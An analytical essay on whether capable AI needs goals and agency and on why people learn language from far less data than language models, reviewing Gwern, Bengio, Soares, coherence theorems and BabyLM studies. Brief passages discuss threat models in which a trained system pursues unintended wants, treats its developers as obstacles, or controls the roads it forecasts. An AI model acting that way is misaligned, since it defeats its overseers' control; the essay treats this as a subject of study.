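A learner that chooses what to observe can need far fewer observations. Suppose 1,023 boxes stand in a row, and only those to the right of some unknown point contain coins. A learner that can choose will open the middle box, then keep opening the middle box of the half that could still contain the point, and find it after 10 boxes. A learner that opens boxes at random will need about 680 on average, because it usually has to open both of the boxes next to the point.

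Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool, so having the option to act can't make it worse. The proof has the same gap as the earlier argument about removing limits, because it compares the best agent with the best tool, not the ones training would find. Gwern accepts that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

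The argument also depends on what counts as an "action". A language model's attention mechanism determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. Gwern counts this as a choice, and it does make models much better. But a model can learn to use attention entirely from prediction loss, without trying to bring about anything in the world. If attention is enough for agency, a purely pretrained model is already an agent, and the claim that intelligence needs agency no longer conflicts with the claim that prediction is enough.

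Running experiments is different, because it changes the world and a learner does it to find something out. That is a goal, though possibly one limited to gaining knowledge. Bengio and colleagues try to keep it limited in this way. Their scaffold can search databases or run programs, but only to reduce the predictor's error on the current question, and any learned component that selects these steps must be judged by the same standard. They therefore allow that a capable system may need to act, but deny that the part that understands must also be the part that acts.

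Even a goal of gaining knowledge can lead to other goals. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a system can make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling what they are about. A traffic forecaster, for example, would become very accurate if it could close the roads. Bengio's ban on training with downstream feedback is meant to prevent this, but it also keeps the predictor from learning from the effects of its own choices as they come in. The predictor can still learn from records of past experiments in a later round of training. Gwern's argument gives us reason to expect the ban to reduce the predictor's ability, but we can't tell from it by how much.

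### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, sees an even closer connection between ability and goals. His 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* says that a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition describes behaviour and makes no claim about what the system feels. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

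His argument is short:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off in a new direction at each obstacle won't finish.
3. A system that reliably finishes must therefore keep returning to its target.
4. Returning to a target despite obstacles is wanting it, in the behavioural sense.

Soares calls the point almost tautological, and given his definition it is. The important questions are where the target is and how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer asks a model each morning what to do next to get a bridge built, follows the advice and reports back in the evening. The bridge gets built despite a flood and a strike. In Soares's sense, the engineer and the model together wanted the bridge. But if she asks the next day how to demolish it, the model may help just as well, because it was her questions that kept the work directed at building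 the bridge.

Soares replies to this kind of case that nobody can write out a complete plan in advance, because the world is too complicated. Even in chess, a system can't list at the start what it will do in every position. Something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. That is true, but the engineer's model does this every morning, and it still has no target that remains once it has answered her question.

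Soares's conclusion about danger requires a system that keeps its target when people want it to stop, and he gives a separate reason to expect one. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals and friends, and later invented birth control. Training a system to achieve one thing might likewise leave it wanting a mix of other things, and a system that is good at getting around obstacles might then treat its developers as another obstacle. This prediction about training doesn't follow from the definition of wanting, so measurements of goal pursuit in current models are a better guide to whether it is true.

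A later review of Soares's post agreed that the persistence investors want and the persistence that worries safety researchers are the same trait, but listed three ways to avoid the danger. A system could want to finish a task but want more strongly to act with integrity. Developers could build its wants so that they don't extend to turning on people. Or developers could decline to build systems that complete long tasks alone, and keep people involved. Gwern expects competition to eliminate this last option.

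### Whether capable agents must maximise something

Another argument is that capable systems will end up with goals whatever their builders intend, because any other way of choosing is wasteful. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it swaps for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and ends up where it started with three pennies less.

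The mathematics comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved a theorem in the 1940s about preferences between gambles. They assumed that an agent can rank any two gambles, that its rankings never go in a circle, that a tiny change in the probabilities never reverses a preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which of them it prefers. Then there is a utility function $u$, a number for each outcome, such that

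$$A \succ B \iff \sum_x p_A(x)\,u(x) > \sum_x p_B(x)\,u(x)$$

The agent prefers gamble $A$ to gamble $B$ exactly when $A$ has the higher expected utility. According to the coherence argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has done most to promote, agents who break these rules waste resources, and sufficiently capable agents won't do that. They will therefore act as if they were maximising a utility function and so, on this argument, will pursue goals.

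Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the last step doesn't follow, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any policy $\pi$ and any complete history of events $h$, and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches gets the maximum score on a utility function built from its own twitching. Karnofsky had said much the same about Google Maps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that we may be able to fit a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. A utility function can also fit the fruit trader, since it may simply like swapping fruit.

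One answer is to let the utility function depend only on the fruit and money the agent ends up with. The trader is then clearly making a mistake. But this restriction assumes that the agent cares about end results, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

A better answer appeals to simplicity. The function fitted to the twitching robot just repeats a description of its behaviour, so we learn nothing new from it. "It prefers checkmate" is short, and it predicts what a good chess program will do in positions nobody has seen before. This is close to the criterion Sutton took from Dennett, that a system has a goal if it is useful to think of it as having one. It preserves the idea of acting towards a goal, but the theorem no longer establishes that a system has one. We have to check, for each system, whether a short description of its aims predicts what it does.

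Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that coherence arguments at least describe a pressure toward consistency. A system that notices its inconsistencies are interfering with its goals has a reason to become more consistent. Developers may also discard systems that waste resources. This is plausible for a system that already has goals, but it doesn't give a system without goals any reason to acquire them.

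Even an agent with goals may not need a utility function. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that an agent can have gaps in its preferences, and so break von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, without being exploitable. Suppose it prefers a holiday in Rome with £10 to the same holiday without the money, but can't rank either against a holiday in Oslo. It might swap Rome with £10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without the £10, and end up £10 worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down.

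Consistency also matters for beliefs, and this supports Bengio's position. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she is certain to lose 20p. A good predictor has to avoid inconsistencies like this, and removing them is a large part of how the Scientist AI is supposed to learn. Becoming more capable can therefore make a system's beliefs more coherent without giving it any preferences.

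### What a general agent has to know

Richens and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion by asking what an agent can do, and ignoring whether its preferences are consistent. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. Their theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other
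- what happens next depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change
- the agent has at least two actions and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal
- for every goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent

A sub-goal might be to reach the kitchen or to turn on the dishwasher. A goal can put several in order and can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The proof uses only a small set of these goals, so the agent doesn't really have to be competent at all of them. The theorem says that anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can work out the environment's probabilities, with an error of at most

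$$\left| \hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a) \right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate recovered from the agent.

To see how the method works, imagine a faulty vending machine that delivers a drink 30% of the time, and a robot that will press its button ten times. We let the robot choose between two ways to succeed, getting at most $r$ drinks or getting more than $r$. When $r$ is 2, the better choice is "more than 2", which has a probability of 0.62. When $r$ is 3, the better choice is "at most 3", with a probability of 0.65. A perfect robot therefore switches at 3, from which we can infer that the machine works between about 26% and 36% of the time. The robot needs something equivalent to a probability to choose correctly,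 even though we never asked it for one.

More repetitions narrow the range, which is why longer goals require a better model. For an event with a true probability of 0.2, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Sub-goals in the longest goals | Agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.089 | 0.253 |
| 501 | 0.028 | 0.080 |
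| 5,001 | 0.009 | 0.025 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For agents that are close to perfect, Richens and colleagues find that the error shrinks faster, on the order of $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. The model can still be inaccurate for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, an error of 0.007 is seven times its true probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

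A second theorem shows that, at the other extreme, even a perfect agent whose goals never extend beyond the next step needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. An agent that only has to press the button most likely to deliver a drink needs to know which button that is, but not how likely any of the buttons is to deliver one.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof doesn't extend to environments that an agent can only partly see, which include most real ones. If a similar result holds for those environments, language models that reliably complete long, unfamiliar tasks must contain world models,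 contrary to what Sutton says.

The theorem doesn't show that a world model requires goals. Anyone who can drive to every address in a city must know its streets, but a street map also contains the streets and has no destination. The theorem also treats goals as inputs. The agent chooses an action for whatever goal it is given, and the proof doesn't require it to have a goal of its own when nobody has supplied one.

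The theorem does suggest that knowledge and agency are closely related. Richens and colleagues point out that a system with an accurate world model can in principle work out how to achieve any well-defined goal without more experience. That would make a very good predictor easy to turn into an agent, as Bengio fears, though how easy depends on how hard the planning is. The rules of Go, for example, are a perfect world model of the game, but reading them isn't enough to make someone a strong player.

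## Why people learn from far less data than language models

People learn from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads in training. Those who think intelligence comes from needs or scarcity could cite this as evidence, because people have bodies to look after and short lives to learn in, and language models have neither. But what people inherit, what they can see and hear, or the size of their brains might also explain why they need less data.

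### The size of the gap

Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. The most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times 200 million.

Practical skills show a similar gap. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting everything the teenager learned in the previous 16 years. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. In reinforcement learning, a language model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands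 of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

The figures for text exaggerate the difference, because people and language models don't learn the same things. A language model also learns law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, and it could presumably train on much less text if it only had to learn what an 18-year-old knows. A fairer test gives both the same amount of data, or tracks both as they learn the same thing.

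### How children speed up

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did both with early vocabulary. His data on children came from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. He used data from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, each with at least three completed checklists.

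Psychologists often picture word learning as filling buckets. Every word has a bucket, each time the child hears the word another drop falls in, and the child starts to say the word when the bucket is full. Frank's "accelerating accumulator" lets the drops get bigger as the child gets older:

$$P_{ij}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i(t) - \delta_j)}}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \ln\frac{t}{a_0} + \ln H$$

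- $P_{ij}(t)$ is the probability that child $i$ says word $j$ at age $t$.
- $\theta_i(t)$ is the child's ability at that age, and $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the word.
- $\xi_i$ (xi) is how efficiently the child learns at the reference age $a_0$, which is 18 months.
- $H$ is a constant for the hours a child is awake.
- $\kappa_i$ (kappa) is the exponent that measures acceleration. If it is 1, the drops stay the same size. If it is more than 1, they grow.

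Suppose a child has a 20% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. The chance at 24 months would be 23% with an exponent of 1 and 65% with an exponent of 11.

Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Simpler versions of the model, which left out acceleration or assumed all children accelerate equally, fitted the data worse. The model matches a pattern parents will recognise, in which a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

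For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, roughly what a child has heard by the age of three. For each word, he measured how quickly the model's predictions of it improved during training. The exponents clustered around 1, meaning that learning did not accelerate. Because training repeatedly on the same transcripts isn't much like growing up, he also trained 180 separate models on 18 different amounts of data, from half a million to 24 million words. Learning didn't accelerate with more data either. Each doubling removed about 20% of the loss that training could still remove, whether the amount of data was small or large, while in children the equivalent share rose with experience.

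The study has several limits. Parents reported what their children said, which depends on how well a child can speak as well as on which words the child knows. The formula uses age in place of the number of words heard, so the exponent reflects the effects of both growing up and gaining experience. The data stop at age three, and most children had too few checklists for a reliable estimate of their own exponent. Frank also had to compare a child's chance of saying a word with how improbable a model rated that word in text. The difference between 11 and 1 is too large to attribute confidently to these problems, but a good statistical fit doesn't show what caused it.

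Frank suggests that children learn from less data partly because their memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and partly because they learn how to learn. For example, a child who knows "cup" and sees a cup next to a whisk can guess that "whisk" means the other object. He doubts that parents' simplified speech explains the difference, because parents don't usually adjust it closely to a child's level, and presenting simple text first hasn't improved language models. Neither of his main suggestions involves a need or a shortage.

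### Language models on a child's diet

Since 2023, researchers in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge have trained models on amounts of text comparable to what a child encounters, with one category limited to 10 million words and another to 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best results. The usual test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million, compared with about 90% for people.

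For ordinary grammar, the data gap is far smaller than 50,000-fold. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM Challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that a child plausibly could. For example, the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed went through their data three to ten times, whereas a child hears each conversation once.

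The gap is wider for constructions that children rarely hear. English speakers turn "The man who is tall can sing" into a question by moving "can", even though "is" comes first. They also know that in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself". Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested models on constructions like these and collected results for children from earlier studies:

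| | Models, 10 million words | Models, 50 million words | Models, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | 55% | 54% | 52% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 53% | 62% | 73% | 58% (4 to 4½) | 89% (6 to 6½) |

A model that guessed would score 50%. The children's percentages aren't directly comparable with the models' because the children did different tasks. But the children improved quickly at both constructions, on probably no more than about 50 million words, while the models improved slowly at one and not at all at the other.

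Yang and colleagues also tried three ways to help the models learn. They trained some on an artificial language of nested brackets first, steered the attention of others towards sentence structure, and made others focus on recent words early in training, to imitate a child's small working memory. Steering attention helped most on general grammar tests, followed by the memory limit, but neither consistently improved results on the rare constructions.

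Models trained on children's conversations learn even less about the world. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 families whose children had worn small cameras at home. Models trained on a single family's speech averaged about 55% on a grammar test, and the same kind of model trained on all the families' speech, about 2.8 million tokens, reached 67%. On a test of everyday knowledge, such as which of two events is plausible, every model scored about 50%, which is chance. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that drawing the same amount of speech from more children made models better at predicting new speech, but the effect on grammar was less clear.

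These datasets cover much less than a whole childhood, but they suggest why text from the home isn't enough. When a parent says "careful, it's hot", the child can also see the pan, which is missing from the transcript a model reads.

### What people inherit

Counting a person's data only from birth may be unfair, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and this could be treated as pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like the parameters of a trained model. Its roughly three billion letters, each one of four kinds, can store at most 750 megabytes, and they also have to describe the rest of the body. The largest models take up terabytes.

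This rules out inheriting a finished model, but an inherited prior could be much more compact. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to predict patterns of cells on a grid that changed according to hidden rules, then trained it on ordinary text. It learned about 1.5 times as fast as a model trained only on ordinary text, and did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. A short program can generate those grids, so a small amount of inherited information might make later learning faster, though a factor of 1.5 is tiny compared with the gap of thousands between the data people and language models need.

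Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple video game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then hid the familiar cues by replacing objects with plain blocks, adding distracting blocks, and disguising the surfaces a player could stand on. When the main cues were all hidden at once, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes had little effect on a reinforcement learning program, because it started with no knowledge of what objects such as ladders were for.

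Prior knowledge therefore made at least a tenfold difference in that game, and probably more, since the players could still rely on their eyesight, their sense of space and their idea that objects persist. But the players were adults, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of this knowledge they inherited and how much they learned in childhood. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) instead built ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, which learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do.

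Patel also replies that evolution can't explain why models still need so much data after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have. Samuel Knoche, who argued in a LessWrong forum post that most of the gap disappears when examined closely, points to in-context learning, which can work from a single example of an unfamiliar notation or one reading of a software library's documentation. But Patel is talking about lasting changes to a model's weights, which still take a great many examples.

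### Sight, sound and touch

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and estimates of how much data this adds differ enormously. Patel thinks sensory data would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still well below a language model's. Knoche counts bits instead of tokens. The eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits of distinct information a second, and a child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which makes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits each, receives 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count the child has received 15 times as much data.

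Counting bits from the eyes overstates how much information people receive, because a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the data the senses deliver. Yet people who have been blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, as Patel and others observe. This is a stronger reason to doubt that the quantity of sensory data is what makes people efficient learners.

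Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He doesn't estimate how many, and a deaf child in a signing family might see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

The evidence from blind and deaf people suggests that the amount of sensory data doesn't explain the difference, but it doesn't show that a mind could learn without any senses. Blind children still handle objects, move about and find out what happens when they drop things. The variety of the data may also matter more than the amount. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, mentions Lampinen's point that internet text is less diverse than the data children learn from.

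Adding pictures hasn't yet made small language models more efficient. The BabyLM Challenge has a category for models that learn from images and text together. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in this category beat the organisers' baseline models in 2024. They still found such models hard to train in 2025, and suspected that the design of the category might be partly responsible. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for everyday experience, such as spending a day in a kitchen.

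### Brain size

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is very large. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, while a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but if it is worth one, the brain is 20 times larger than the model.

How much data could a bigger model save? Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained a model called Chinchilla, fitted a formula to the loss of many language models:

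$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ the extra loss from having too little data.
- $\alpha$ is 0.34 and $\beta$ is 0.28.

Training computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. For a fixed amount of computation, loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. The parameter term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term, so the two terms add up to 1.82 times the data term.

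Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 without making the total any worse. Since the data term is proportional to $1/D^{0.28}$, the model can manage with less data by a factor of

$$1.82^{\,1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

A model with 20 times the parameters, Patel's figure for the brain, would need about 4.5 times less data. Even the maximum factor of 8.5 would reduce 10 trillion tokens only to about 1.2 trillion, still nearly 6,000 times what a person gets. The argument would also fail with different exponents. If both were 0.35, the maximum factor would be about 7.

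The calculation assumes that the model started with the best balance of parameters and data. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. If the parameter term were three times the data term, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 140. But a model with the best balance would have reached the same loss with less data, so much of that reduction comes from undoing the developer's choice.

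The formula also describes only the usual way of training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes training extremely oversized networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very large adjustments to the weights at each step. He thinks brains do something similar and that this is why they generalise well. If he is right, size could matter much more than the formula implies, but this is a hypothesis about a kind of training that leading developers don't use. Patel is right that, with their current methods, size alone can't close the gap.

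### Practising in imagination

A learner with a good world model can practise without collecting new data, much as a chess player can try out moves in her head. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond to its actions and uses the predictions to search for good moves. It also revisits old experience as its model improves, so it learns more from the same data.

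Its designers tested it on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps in each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 1 is the human score, its median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, and it beat the human score in 15 games. Its performance varied widely between games. It scored about 62,000 in *Asterix*, where people scored 8,500, but only 100 in *Private Eye*, where people scored about 70,000. The games it did worst in tend to require a long search before any reward appears, and people start that search already knowing what a door or a clue is.

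Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing *Minecraft*. It used the recordings to build a simulation of the game, then practised inside the simulation. After this training it could find diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. It was the first program to do this without playing the real game during training, and it did better than earlier methods that had used 100 times as much data. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours had labels for the keys the players had pressed, the program still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

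Dreamer 4 used rewards to decide what to practise, but it learned how the world works by making predictions. If people learn from less data for the same reason, their efficiency doesn't depend on having needs.

Byrnes doubts that these programs show what many people think they do. Imagined games are still practice, and he considers the total number of games, real and imagined, relevant to how a system learns. People can replay memories too, but they mostly take in nothing new while doing so. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 do show that a machine can learn from less data by using more computation. No one has yet built a world model general enough for a language model to practise everything it is supposed to learn.

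### Innate rewards

Drives are central to only one of the explanations. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, told Patel in December 2025 that much of what evolution built into the brain may be in its loss functions, the brain's equivalents of a training loss. Different parts of the brain could have different loss functions, which switch on at different stages of development and together act as a curriculum. This would be consistent with the genome's small size, since a rule for what to learn takes much less space than the knowledge itself. For example, an infant whose brain rewarded it for looking at faces would learn more about people in the same number of waking hours.

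A changing curriculum might help explain why children's learning accelerates, although no one has tested this. But many of Marblestone's loss functions wouldn't be drives. For example, part of the visual system could learn to predict the next image without making the child want anything. Drives such as hunger and curiosity could reduce the amount of data a child needs by directing the child towards useful experience. Knoche accepts that innate rewards are probably part of the explanation, mainly because a reward for novelty helps programs explore games where points are rare. He reads Byrnes as doubting that they are a large part.

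Giving small language models something like a social reward has had modest results. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They then rewarded it for suitable replies, using four different measures of suitability, such as similarity to the replies of a larger model playing a child. The model scored 56.1% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, before the rewards and between 55.1% and 56.4% afterwards. Training the model directly to prefer real replies to random ones made it better at recognising fitting replies but not at grammar. In a related study that Padovani and colleagues describe, a model that learned partly from a teacher's feedback learned words better than one trained only on text.

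In 2025, the BabyLM Challenge added a category for models that learn from a teacher model. Charpentier and colleagues report that some entries in it beat the baseline, but that scores were generally higher in the ordinary text category. None of the rewards used in the new category resembles a toddler's wish for a biscuit or a parent's attention, so the results can't refute Marblestone's view, but they don't support it either.

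### Three readings of the gap

Patel, Byrnes and Knoche agree that people learn from less data than current AI systems, but they draw different conclusions from it.

Patel thinks people are on a different scaling curve. He doesn't claim to know why, but he suspects evolution found good loss functions and settings for the brain's learning. He also thinks AI companies can make a lot of money without getting models to learn from as little data as people do. A model may need an enormous amount of practice to learn accounting, but it can then apply what it learned across billions of conversations.

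Byrnes expects someone to discover a much better algorithm. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a system as capable and as fast as a person, and even train it from scratch.

Knoche attributes the gap to unfair comparisons, small models, and known techniques that developers haven't combined at scale. He thinks no major ingredient is missing. Closing the gap would usually take more computation, so he doesn't expect the gaming card to be enough.

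Knoche argued that teenagers don't really learn to drive in 30 hours, because they have already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. Byrnes agreed that counting only the 30 hours was unfair, but pointed out that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books. If one could, he argued, someone would have used it, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche answered that the computer in a car is too small to run such a system. He gave about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving.

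Byrnes has the stronger argument. Knoche has shown that the raw figures are misleading, but his estimate is a forecast about a system that doesn't exist, and it gives that system two years of driving, while a teenager needs a few dozen hours. The results on rare grammatical constructions also support Byrnes and Patel, because those models were trained on about as many words as a child hears and still learned more slowly. These results don't show that a single algorithm explains the difference, or that such an algorithm would run on cheap hardware.

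### The share due to drives and scarcity

Marblestone's hypothesis gives drives a role in this gap, but no one has estimated how much of it they explain. The other proposed explanations, inherited knowledge of objects, a larger network and a better world model, would each reduce the data a learner needs whether or not it had drives.

Scarcity has a clearer but indirect role. Knoche suggests that because a lifetime limits how much an animal can experience, evolution favored large brains that learn more from each event, despite the energy they use. Griffiths made a similar argument about limited time. AI developers had plenty of text, but computation was expensive, so they had little reason to use less data. They could easily have used less, since training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text.

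On this account, scarcity led brains to become efficient, but it isn't what makes them efficient now. Training GPT-2 on only as many words as a child hears didn't make it learn like a child. The limit did more to push researchers to design better models. GPT-BERT, which won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024, combines two ways of predicting missing words. In the comparison by Bazin and colleagues, it scored 81% on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% after training on 100 million.

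## Experiments that give learners limits, needs or control

Researchers have limited a learner's data by training GPT-2 on only as many words as a child hears. They have also restricted what a network can remember or inherit, given networks something like a need, and compared learners that control their experience with learners that only watch. These experiments can tell us more than comparing people with language models, because people and language models differ in too many ways at once. But an experiment shows the effect of a limit, a need or control over experience only if the learners it compares are otherwise the same, and several of the best-known experiments don't meet that condition.

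### Starting small

Children learn language while their memory and attention span are still growing. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested whether this might be an advantage. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network read one word at a time and fed its internal state back in as a form of memory. To predict "see" rather than "sees", it had to keep track of the plural "boys" through the clause "who chase dogs".

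The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start, but it succeeded in two other set-ups. In the first, he began with simple sentences and increased the share of complex ones over five stages. In the second, the network got the full language throughout, but he initially erased its memory after every three or four words, then lengthened the interval in stages until he stopped erasing it. The second set-up needed a longer first stage, with 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the network eventually performed as well as in the first.

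Elman suggested that limited resources might be "a necessary prerequisite" for learning some complex things. This is much stronger than saying that limits help, because it implies that a learner with a full adult memory couldn't have learned the language at all.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences. They used similar languages and added rules about meaning, such as that only people can walk a dog. Half of their 240 networks began with simple sentences and half with the full mixture. Starting with simple sentences didn't help in any of the six kinds of language, and overall it made the networks perform worse. They eventually found that doing so helped in one contrived language, where every sentence was complex and a clause gave no information about the noun it described.

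Elman's settings may explain the difference. When Rohde and Plaut copied them, including initial weights very close to zero, networks that began with the full language had an error of 0.088 and those that started small had 0.107. With Rohde and Plaut's own settings, the error was 0.0042. Elman's first network may therefore have failed because its training was badly tuned, not because it could remember too much.

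This experiment tested only simplified sentences. In a longer study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) reported that limited memory wasn't necessary either, and that both restrictions did more harm as the language became more like English. They argue that recurrent networks start small anyway, learning patterns between neighbouring words before longer ones, so removing long sentences only delays the longer patterns.

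Language models have since learned far more complicated grammar without any period of poor memory, so such a period is not necessary, though it could still make learning more efficient. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) separates Elman's idea that learners benefit from easier material first from his idea that a poor memory forces them to break language into reusable chunks. Recent experiments have given more support to the second idea.

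The brain also becomes less changeable with age, and people who begin a second language after early childhood usually find it harder to learn. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of languages and delayed the second one. The delay alone didn't make the second language harder for the models to learn, but making their weights harder to change partway through training did. This limit made the models more like people, but it didn't make them better at learning languages.

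### Memory that fades

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has a perfect record of every word in its input window. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, made this memory fade by multiplying each earlier word's attention weight by a retention value:

$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < E \\ 1 - \left(\dfrac{d - E + 1}{n - E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & \text{if } E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

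- $d$ is how many tokens back the earlier word is, and $n$ is the length of the window.
- $E$ is the size of a short buffer in which memory stays perfect.
- $\alpha$ controls how steeply memory fades after that, and $e$ is the constant 2.718.

With a window of 256 tokens, a buffer of 10 and an $\alpha$ of 2, a word 10 tokens back keeps 64% of its weight, one 50 tokens back keeps 28%, and one 100 tokens back keeps 17%.

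Thamma and Heilbron trained small models on the 10-million-word BabyLM collection. They paired each fading model with an ordinary one that had the same starting weights and was trained on the same text in the same order, which is a much better control than Elman had.

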